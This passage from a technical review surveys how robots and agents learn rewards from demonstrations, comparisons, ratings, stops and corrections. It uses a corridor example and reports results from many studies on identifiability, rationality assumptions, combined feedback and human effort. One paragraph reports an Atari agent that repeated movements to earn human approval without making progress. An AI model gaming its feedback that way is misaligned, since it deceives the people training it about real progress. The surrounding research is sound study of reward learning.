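Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. The learner first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then picks the environment where the best behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward it is still unsure about. This took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The method also assumes that the learner knows the features and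 the demonstrator's β.

The choice of queries can even change which kind of feedback works best. Larian and colleagues tested 50 layouts of a task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava, which had by far the largest penalty. When they picked queries at random, stops led to better behaviour on new layouts than comparisons did. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

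Another test used a teacher that first selected a small set of layouts and then the most informative queries within them. With this teacher, all four kinds of feedback led to almost perfect behaviour on new layouts, but stops required an average of 12 layouts and demonstrations only 5.5. The teacher already knew the true reward, so the test shows what ideal teaching could achieve. Someone who can't write the reward down would find it hard to pick queries this way.

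### What remains unknown even with ideal data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward no amount of data can show, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The simplest is a change of scale, because a person with penalties of 10 and 30 makes the same choices as one with penalties of 1 and 3 if neither makes mistakes. Feedback also can't reveal the reward for places the robot can never reach, such as a tile behind a locked door.

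Potential-based shaping gives every tile a number, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the potential of the new tile minus that of the old one. (With discounting, the new tile's potential is first multiplied by the discount factor.) If the potential rises by 3 with every row towards the doors, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. Every complete crossing gains 12 because it moves forward four rows overall. The returns of A, B and C change from −7, −6 and −10 to 5, 6 and 2, but the differences between them stay the same.

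Demonstrations and comparisons of complete routes cannot reveal whether such a bonus exists. The bonus is also harmless, because a robot gains nothing from it by shuffling forward and back. Comparisons of short clips can reveal the bonus if people judge by the reward within each clip, since a step forward gains 3 and a step sideways gains nothing. If people judge by regret, the potentials cancel out in short clips too.

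When people make random mistakes, their error rate indicates the size of the difference in return, so their comparisons can determine both penalties. If they choose B over A 73% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, and β = 1, then w − 2s is about 1 and 4s is about 4, so s is about 1 and w about 3. Even if β is unknown, the ratio of the two differences gives w = 3s. Error-free comparisons could only place w between 2s and 6s.

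Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward for every possible step. This holds only if people's mistakes follow the formula exactly and each pair is compared enough times to measure how often people make mistakes on it.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will do with the reward. Most of the ideal data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because they show only which option is better, not by how much.

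A new environment is riskier because the chance of each outcome can change. Suppose a polished tile makes the robot slip into the puddle half the time. Slipping has a reward of −4 and staying dry has a reward of −1, so the average is −2.5. Rewards of +10 for slipping and −15 for staying dry have the same average, so choices based on averages can't rule them out. If someone roughens the floor and the robot slips only a tenth of the time, the true average becomes −1.3, but the wrong rewards give −12.5. This problem arises when the reward can depend freely on where a step ends, so a learner that knows the reward consists only of penalties for steps and wet tiles would avoid it.

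When several rewards fit the feedback, most methods pick one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the robot has seen only a demonstration of B, knows that s = 1 and that w is at most 30, and finds B blocked. Taking A could lose it as much as 24 compared with C, while taking C could lose it at most 4 compared with A. It should therefore take C, although with the true penalty of 3, C earns 3 less than A. The comparison of A with C would have shown the robot that A was better.

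### When the learner misjudges β

Suppose the robot knows that s = 1 and thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The true value is 3, so B is the better route, but the person might choose A by mistake. The robot's belief after one answer depends on the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Belief that w = 3 after the answer "B" | Belief that w = 3 after the answer "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 44% |
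| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

One wrong answer makes the robot almost certain of the wrong penalty if it assumes a high β. Assuming a low β slows its learning, but it still leans towards the right penalty when most answers are correct.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated grids, where overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. They prove that if the person never errs, the true reward remains one of the best fits whatever β the learner assumes. But the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise guessing low when β is uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this when data is limited, as deliberately underestimating the demonstrator's reliability gave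 the best results there.

Overestimating the demonstrator's reliability (β) can severely reduce performance. Baur and colleagues trained agents in a simulated grid on a reward learned from one demonstration, and scored them from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for near-optimal behaviour. The agents averaged 95 when the learner assumed the right β, but about 10 when it assumed a β that was too high.

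Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they weren't, even with the same β for both. A careless demonstrator might take any of hundreds of pointless routes, whatever they think of water, while a comparison of A and B limits them to two routes that differ in a useful way.

β can also differ between channels, because some signals are harder to give. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give demonstrations with slippery controls and to answer easy comparisons. They estimated each person's β for each kind of feedback from tasks where the reward was known, then used it to learn the reward in a new task. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the robot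 could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small, and the method requires people to pursue a reward that someone else has given them.

Reliability can also vary within one kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a separate rationality parameter β for each comparison, so that judgments likely to reflect a bias have less influence on the reward model.

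But β only describes how often people make mistakes, not which ones. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β helped with people who thought too little about the future or paid attention only to extreme moments, but not with people who overestimated the chance of a good outcome. If someone sends the robot down route A because they expect the puddle to have dried, a lower β makes the robot less sure that they don't mind water, but the robot can't learn from β that they were wrong about the puddle.

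## Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

In the corridor, a demonstration of route B and a preference for A over C together imply that the penalty for a wet tile is between two and six times the penalty for a step. Neither is enough to establish that range alone. Most research on combining feedback has used demonstrations and preferences, usually with the demonstrations first.

### Demonstrations, then preferences

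Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined these two kinds of feedback in nine games. An agent that learns only from preferences starts by acting more or less at random, so the first clips people compare may show nothing useful. Their agent therefore began by cloning an expert's play, then trained on comparisons of its own clips, as Christiano and colleagues' agents had. Throughout training, an extra loss based on the demonstrations also pushed the agent to value the expert's actions above the alternatives.

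In most runs, a program answered the comparisons according to the true game score. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which require long exploration before any reward. In Q\*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and 1,100 answers played better than agents trained with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

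In Enduro, the demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert played this game badly, and agents trained by any of the tested methods could beat human play. The corridor robot would have the same problem if someone always demonstrated route C but preferred B to C when asked. The comparisons would favour B, while the extra loss would keep pushing the robot towards C. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out that loss during training, but it didn't help significantly.

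They also created comparisons automatically by ranking the expert's clips above the early agent's. This helped in Private Eye, where training on preferences otherwise undid much of what the agent had learned by imitation. It hurt in Breakout, because the expert never used the best tactic, sending the ball behind the wall.

### When to start and stop asking

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that, under their assumptions, a robot that chooses its own questions gets at least as much information by collecting demonstrations before asking them as it would in the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing it. In the corridor, a robot that starts with questions may ask about A and B, a question that a demonstration of B would have answered.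 After the demonstration, it can ask about A and C instead. In simulations, the advantage of starting with demonstrations was small but consistent.

Their method, DemPref, also decides when to stop. It subtracts the cost of each possible question from the information it expects to gain, and stops when even the best question has a negative result. Suppose the robot knows that a step costs 1 and thinks a wet tile is equally likely to cost 1 or 3. It keeps asking about A and B, and the person keeps choosing B. With β = 1, the value of each question is:

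| Question | Belief beforehand that a wet tile costs 3 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 73% | 0.13 bits |
| 3 | 88% | 0.07 bits |
| 4 | 95% | 0.03 bits |

If the designer sets a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the robot stops after three. Planning several questions ahead wouldn't change this decision, because later answers partly repeat the information in earlier ones.

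In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions alone. More demonstrations didn't always help. On a robot-arm task that was hard to demonstrate well, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though three were still better than none.

Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a physical arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. People thought the robot did the task better after the combined training, and they preferred that way of teaching. When the block was closer than in training, the robot taught only by demonstration sometimes didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. But people didn't find the combined method easier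 to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

This sequence is harder to extend to other kinds of feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that it has no obvious place for demonstrations of what not to do, or for rankings of demonstrations.

### Averaging separate reward models

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of six kinds of feedback. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The fifth, a description, gives a value to a group of similar situations, such as all wet tiles, and the sixth compares two such groups. Programs generated the feedback for ten simulated environments, including walking robots and road traffic, using 10,000 segments or groups for each kind.

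Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several environments. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. However, the program calculated each description by averaging the true reward over a group. A person could hardly give 10,000 such accurate values, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice.

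They also checked how closely each reward model's predictions correlated with the true reward. This turned out to be a poor guide to how well the trained agent performed. In a task with a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agents did badly. In one with a humanoid, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations. The corridor shows how this can happen:

| Source of the returns | A | B | C | Correlation with the true returns | Route the robot takes |
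|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −7 | −6 | −10 | 1 | B |
| Model 1 | −5.9 | −6 | −10 | 0.97 | A |
| Model 2 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.69 | B |

Model 1 is nearly right everywhere but makes a small mistake about which route is best, while Model 2 gets the best route right but is wrong about almost everything else. Developers therefore need to train an agent on a reward model and watch what it does before they trust the model.

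Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six models, first with equal weights and also with more weight on predictions that were more certain. For a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes did worse.

Averaging can fail even when every piece of feedback is correct. Suppose the designer allows the penalty for a wet tile to be anything from 0 to 30, and each step has a penalty of 1. A model trained only on demonstrations of B learns a wet-tile penalty of 30, the upper limit. A model trained only on the answer "A is better than C" learns a penalty of 0, which fits that answer best. The average is 15, which ranks C well above A, contrary to the person's answer.

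### Fitting one reward to all the feedback

A learner can avoid this by fitting a single reward to all the feedback together. With β = 1, the best fit to one demonstration of B and one preference for A over C is a penalty of about 4, which ranks all three routes correctly.

Baur and colleagues built MAVRL on this principle. It combines the probabilities of all the feedback under each possible reward R:

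P(R | feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Each kind of feedback has its own model of the person: the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, cutpoints for ratings, the hazard model for stops, and a Boltzmann model of each action for demonstrations. One neural network estimates the reward for every state and action, along with its uncertainty. A second network estimates the best return available after each action, which the models of demonstrations and stops need. Training adjusts both networks to fit all the feedback at once.

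The designer doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, but the β assumed for each kind of feedback still acts as a weight.

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In these results, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score can exceed 100:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
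|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

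Combining all four kinds of feedback was best or joint best in four tasks, and no single kind did well in all of them. But in LunarLander, the agent did worse with all four kinds than with demonstrations alone. Fitting one reward to all the feedback worked better than averaging separate models, which scored only 54.9 on the cliff grid and 59.9 in LunarLander.

The comparison with single kinds favours the mix, since it received all the feedback that the single kinds received separately. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the same total number of items for every combination, 64 in most tasks and 256 in LunarLander:

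| Task | Best single kind | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

On the grids, most of the full mix's advantage disappeared, so much of it had probably come from the extra feedback. Demonstrations and ratings still worked well together on two of the three grids. In LunarLander, the full mix did better with 256 items than it had with 800, because a search had found a better way to divide the items among the four kinds of feedback. The search compared divisions using the trained agent's true score, which developers wouldn't have if they needed people to supply the reward.

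### When one kind of feedback is bad

Feedback of different kinds can also correct errors in one another. Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind at a time without telling the learner. The simulated person answered comparisons or gave demonstrations almost at random, rated behaviour inconsistently, or was much slower to stop the agent than the learner assumed. On the cliff grid, the scores changed as follows:

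| Corrupted feedback | Learning from that kind alone | Learning from all four |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 → 46.9 | 100 → 90.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 → 15.0 | 100 → 38.1 |
| Ratings | 41.1 → 29.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84.1 → 29.0 | 100 → 100 |
| All four | | 100 → 43.2 |

Bad demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting all the feedback, even though the learner had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. This is probably because the learner assumed much too high a β for the demonstrator, the error that Ghosal and colleagues warn against.

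### Choosing which kind to ask for

DemPref collects feedback in a fixed order, but a robot could instead decide before each request which kind of feedback would help most. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose between asking for a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a yes-or-no judgment of one trajectory. It translates each possible answer into a set of trajectories the person accepts and a set they reject. If someone corrects trajectory A to B, for example, they accept B and reject A. This puts all four kinds of feedback on the same scale, so the robot can find the most informative request of each kind and compare them.

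When all requests counted as equal effort, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences. This makes sense in the corridor, where a demonstration is the better first request. Once the robot knows that the penalty is 1 for a step and either 1 or 3 for a wet tile, a demonstration and a question about A and B each provide about 0.16 bits, so the robot may as well choose the easier request.

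The benefit was clearest when the robot had to make all 20 requests from the same starting position. Further demonstrations from there would be almost identical to the first, so a robot that could ask only for demonstrations learned little from them.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also assigned each kind of feedback a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no answer. The robot then asked for more yes-or-no answers. Its choice also depends on how the formula uses the costs. INQUIRE divides the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration needs only about 1.9 times as much information as a yes-or-no answer to be worth requesting, despite having four times the cost. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which chooses between kinds of questions for labelling data, divides by the cost itself, and under that rule the demonstration would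 need four times as much information.

In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a robot can ask what the person prefers, ask them to demonstrate a skill, do the task itself or leave it to them. It can make a request that wouldn't be worthwhile for the current task alone if the answer will help with many later ones.

INQUIRE's simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the method assumed the same β for every kind of feedback. A real person's slightly clumsy demonstration may still be useful, but a mistaken yes or no tells the robot the opposite of what the person intended. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest estimating a separate β for each kind of feedback, which would also change what the robot asks for.

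### Results with real people

Metz et al. and Baur et al. used only simulated people. In MAVRL's main tests, the learner interpreted the simulated answers using the same kinds of formulas that had generated them. Real people may not follow those formulas.

When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program's answers with those of human contractors, the agent performed about the same in most games and better in one, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent then got stuck repeating movements that earned this approval without making progress.

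More recent tests with people have also tended to combine only two or three kinds of feedback. In Merker and colleagues' study of targeted questions, the 12 participants answered preference queries, but the researchers supplied the initial demonstrations. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people gave both demonstrations and corrections in words. For a test on a physical arm, the researchers combined their corrections with expert demonstrations, and the robot had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

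*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that learns first from demonstrations, then from its own experience and people's corrections. The system trains a value function to evaluate the actions instead of inferring how reliable each kind of feedback is. The policy receives a label showing whether each action had a high advantage, much as π0.7's policy receives quality labels.

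## What each kind of feedback costs the person who gives it

Fitzgerald and colleagues' robot weighed the value of each request against its cost, but the researchers set the costs themselves. Real costs are harder to measure because each kind of feedback requires several things of a person at once. To demonstrate route B, someone needs to have the robot in front of them, learn its controls, and spend as long as the crossing takes. To compare A with B, they can sit at a screen, but they have to watch two recordings, notice the puddle in one of them, and perhaps wait while the robot works out its next question. To give a push, they need some strength and must have been watching all along.

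### Four kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of feedback in an online study of 144 people. Half of them taught a simulated lunar lander by flying it themselves with four keys, giving a video of a landing a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two videos, and using a slider to mark the best part of a video. The other half gave the same four kinds of feedback on image captions by typing a caption, judging one, choosing between two, and marking the parts of the picture that best justified one.

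Throughout, a circle on the screen kept changing colour, and people had to press a key whenever it turned pink. Slower reactions on this secondary task suggest that the main task takes up more of a person's attention. People also rated their own mental effort.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when flying than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking parts |
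| Self-rated mental effort | Marking hardest; choosing harder than thumbs | Marking hardest |
| Time per answer | Marking slowest; choosing slower than flying or thumbs | Marking slowest |
| Order of preference | Flying, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, typing, marking |

Marking the best part felt hardest and took longest in both tasks, but people's responses to the circle don't confirm that it was the most demanding. In the image task, they reacted to the circle fastest while marking. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people slow down on demanding work, which leaves them more chances to respond to the circle. The responses also suggest that flying the lander took more attention than giving a thumbs up or down, although flying was the most popular choice.

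Demonstrations were not the hardest kind of feedback to give. The researchers had expected them to be, because they thought feedback would become harder as the number of possible responses grew, and four keys allow over a million different flights in just ten steps. But a person flying a lander only has to look at where it is drifting and press a key. The corridor robot, which moves between tiles, would probably be about as easy to demonstrate. The result may not carry over to a robot arm, which has to be moved in three dimensions, turned to the right angle and told when to grip.

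Koppol and colleagues group corrections and stops with marking because all three also require the person to decide which part of the behaviour to respond to. Of the three, they tested only marking, so their results don't show that pushing a robot is hard.

### Ratings and comparisons by the minute

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people spent half an hour rating one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and another half hour comparing pairs of them. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. A comparison involves watching twice as much video, which accounts for some of the difference. In a running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked so similar.

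People also found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally. After the same amount of human time, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

These ratings were just "good" or "bad". A finer scale might slow people down, but it could also give the agent more information. When one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight levels, agents learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments and generally didn't find it difficult, although some used certain levels only once.

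The interface can matter as much as the kind of feedback. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a tool for comparing groups of behaviours instead of single pairs. People gave 86.7% more preferences with it in the same time, and it led to better policies in seven of ten sessions. The choice of comparisons matters too. In *CRED* (2026), people's median workload score was 1.83 with the paper's selection method and 2.33 and 2.67 with two others.

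Faster answers can also be worse. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to compare recordings, each up to eight seconds long, of a robot arm moving drinks cans. Half used a plain interface with two videos side by side. The other half used a tool that picked out collisions and other key moments, showed where a recording was unusual, and suggested a break when someone contradicted an earlier answer. Everyone compared 115 pairs, including ten repeats.

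| | Plain interface | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Time per pair | 11.7 s | 16.3 s |
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The tool made no clear difference to mental load. Whether it was worth the extra time depends on how much more information each answer gave the learner, which we can estimate from the repeated pairs. If every answer is a choice between two options and has the same independent chance of being a slip, the two agreement rates correspond to slips in about 12% of answers with the plain interface and 6% with the tool. Each answer then carries at most 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 with the tool. That is about 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute, so the extra information per answer roughly made up for the slower pace.

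This estimate equates consistency with accuracy, but someone who overlooks the same collision twice gives the same wrong answer both times. Boredom is a separate burden. In Lyu and colleagues' preliminary study, one person called the work "incredibly tedious" after only 36 pairs.

### Demonstrating with a robot arm

The effort a demonstration takes depends a good deal on how the person controls the robot. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had 12 students guide a robot arm by hand, with a virtual-reality controller, and with a spacemouse, a joystick-like device for one hand. Guiding by hand needed the least practice and was the least mentally demanding and frustrating, but it was the most physically tiring. Most of the students preferred it for completing a single task, but most said they would choose remote control to collect a large set of demonstrations.

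Guiding by hand also adds a step after the demonstration. The robot has to replay the movement so that the system can record the commands and take camera pictures without the person's hand in the way. In a task that required pressing hard on a hand-sanitiser pump, the first replay didn't reproduce the force, so every demonstration needed a second replay. The resulting policy was worse than those trained on remote-control demonstrations. On the other two tasks, opening a drawer and turning over a glass, hand-guided demonstrations gave the best policies.

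Li and colleagues then mixed a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the virtual-reality controller. On those two tasks, the mixture did about 20% better on average than data from one device alone. But all the training data came from one experienced person, so it is unclear how well this would work with beginners.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, timed eight people who taught an arm by hand, with a joystick, and with hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The percentages show how often the robot succeeded when it replayed what they had taught:

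| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 17 s, 88% | 26 s, 99% | 38 s, 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
| Wrap a cable | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

The joystick was the most reliable device for the peg, which the robot could grasp from straight above. It was slower when people had to turn the gripper precisely, because they had to split the movement into shifts and rotations and remember what each button did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mental demand of guiding by hand at 1.7, the joystick at 3.9 and gestures at 3.7. The joystick was the least physically demanding. All eight people found guiding by hand easiest, but two would choose gestures in future.

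### When every answer is tiring

Merker and colleagues found that comparing videos takes little physical effort for most people. However, even answering questions can exhaust someone with a severe disability.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with paralysis. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, and each of them expressed preferences about its speed, its distance and how often it should notify them. They did this in three ways:

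- A questionnaire, in which they picked settings for seven situations, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot.
- Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 answers. The researchers stopped people after 30 minutes, by which time they had given about 41.

That is 44 seconds per comparison, over six times as long as in White and colleagues' study, and all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Few robots would ask that many questions, though. Bıyık and colleagues taught a robot arm with one demonstration and 15 well-chosen questions. At 44 seconds each, those questions would take 11 minutes, which is still longer than either alternative.

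People rated free comments as less work than comparisons on every scale of a standard workload survey. The ratings for comments and the settings questionnaire were much closer. Comments took less mental and physical effort but scored slightly worse on overall effort and frustration, mainly because of one person who had come straight from the comparisons and was worn out. Shankar and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings, and they didn't test which method made the robot behave best. The settings questionnaire was quick partly because the researchers had already worked out what to ask.

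### Feedback while the robot is working

Someone who gives feedback during a task also has to keep watching, often while doing something else. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort the contents of crates that a robot carried back and forth in a virtual workshop. For 21 of them, a window opened after every third crate so they could indicate, with a thumbs up or down, whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The other 23 could open the same window whenever they liked.

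The prompted group gave 9.2 answers on average and the unprompted group 5.2, with no clear difference in mental load or in time per answer. Prompting is clearly better when measured by effort per answer. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted answers matched much more closely how safe people later said they had felt. A person startled by a robot will probably press thumbs down at once, whereas a prompt may arrive after the reaction has faded.

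The prompts were also badly timed because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. A safety stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always "enough" in a literal sense. Better prompts might narrow the gap.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) compared judging with instructing in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Knox and Stone used for TAMER. Ten people judged the car's last action and ten others suggested its next one. Those who made suggestions gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was about twice as accurate. They also used a larger share of their opportunities to advise, but with groups this small that difference could be due to chance.

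This seems to contradict the idea that judging is easier than instructing, but Bignold and colleagues had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand, which removed most of the skill that instructing normally requires. They also suspect that reaction time hurt the judges. People had half a second to respond at each step. The right direction in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so a late "go left" is still good advice, whereas a late "wrong" is applied to a different action, which may have been right. Suggestions would lose this advantage in a task where the best action changed at every step.

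### What a minute of feedback buys

Suppose a demonstration on a robot arm takes 50 seconds, which is within the range in Vanc and colleagues' study. In that time, a person working at the speeds in White and colleagues' study could give about 7 preferences or 12 ratings.

This is only an illustration, because the speeds come from other people doing other tasks. The clips in White and colleagues' study lasted a second or two, while a demonstration covers a whole task. Watching two recordings of a 50-second task would take 50 seconds even side by side. The demonstration figure leaves out practice, failed attempts and resetting the scene, and the preference figure leaves out waiting. Bıyık and colleagues' participants waited about 45 seconds for each question, and at that rate a person would answer one question instead of seven.

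Whether a demonstration saves time also depends on how much the robot learns from each kind of feedback. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulated tasks, one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. At 6.9 seconds each, those questions would take 1.2 to 2.9 minutes, longer than a 50-second demonstration.

In the corridor, however, questions can provide more information than a demonstration that takes as long. When the robot is unsure only whether the penalty for a wet tile is 1 or 3, one question about A and B is as informative as a demonstration. Seven answers take as long as a demonstration and provide about four times as much information. But the robot can only ask about B if it knows that B exists, so it may still need a demonstration first.

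Time per signal would be a poor measure of the effort that corrections and stops require. Pressing a stop button takes an instant, but someone has to watch the whole run in case it is needed. A dash in the table below means that there is no comparable figure, not that the feedback takes no time or effort.

| Channel | Time per signal | Mental load | Physical effort | Skill and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
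| Ratings | 4 s for a short clip | Usually lower than for preferences | — | Recognising good behaviour; a screen or keys |
| Preferences | 7 s for short clips, 12–16 s for longer ones, 44 s for people with paralysis | Depends on the questions and the interface | Low for most people | Spotting what differs; a screen |
| Demonstrations | 17–75 s on a robot arm | Low by hand, higher by remote control | High by hand, low with a joystick | Doing the task and controlling the robot; usually the robot itself |
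| Corrections and stops | — | — | — | Noticing trouble in time; a robot at work and constant attention |
| Trajectory sketches | — | — | — | Showing depth on a flat picture; a camera image |
| Eye gaze | No extra time per glance, but the tracker needs calibrating | Higher if people in headsets have to control where they look | — | Doing or watching the task; an eye tracker |

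## The reasons and memories behind a decision

That table has no entry for explaining a decision, because none of the six channels collects explanations. Suppose the sign at the start of the corridor points left. One person reads it, drives the robot along route B and takes the left door. Another has worked in the building for years and takes the left door out of habit, without considering the sign. Their demonstrations can match step for step, and they could also give the same ratings, prefer the same crossings, correct the robot at the same moment and draw the same line. Even their gaze could match if the second person happens to glance at the sign. The difference matters for the robot because the sign may point right tomorrow.

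### What more days would show

When the sign points right, one person goes right and the other still goes left. A robot with a memory can therefore learn from ordinary demonstrations that the choice of door depends on the sign, even if nobody mentions it, as long as it sees enough days to rule out other explanations. If the robot considers 20 other details, such as whether the lights are on, each might have an even chance of matching the person's choice on any given day. After five days, each detail would have a 1 in 32 chance of having matched every time, so on average 0.6 of the 20 would still fit. After ten days, the average would be 0.02. But if every recording comes from a week when the sign never changed, more recordings from that week won't help.

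Some questions remain however long the robot watches. The second person keeps going left when the sign points right. Perhaps they want the correct door and are careless, or perhaps they just like the left one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the things the person wants into the things they do:

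p(R) = π

Suppose the robot already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict what they would do in any situation. It still can't work back to R, because for every possible reward function there is some planner that produces π. Three extreme explanations fit anybody:

- The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they do take, and picks whichever action pays most at once.
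- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and reliably picks whichever pays least.

For instance, two explanations fit the choice of Route B equally well: the person dislikes water and plans well, or they love long walks and wet floors but always pick the route they will enjoy least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual way to decide among several, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to produce π, and the extreme ones contain almost nothing else. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The result assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann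 also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the extreme ones, because it has to record how strongly each human bias acts in each situation.

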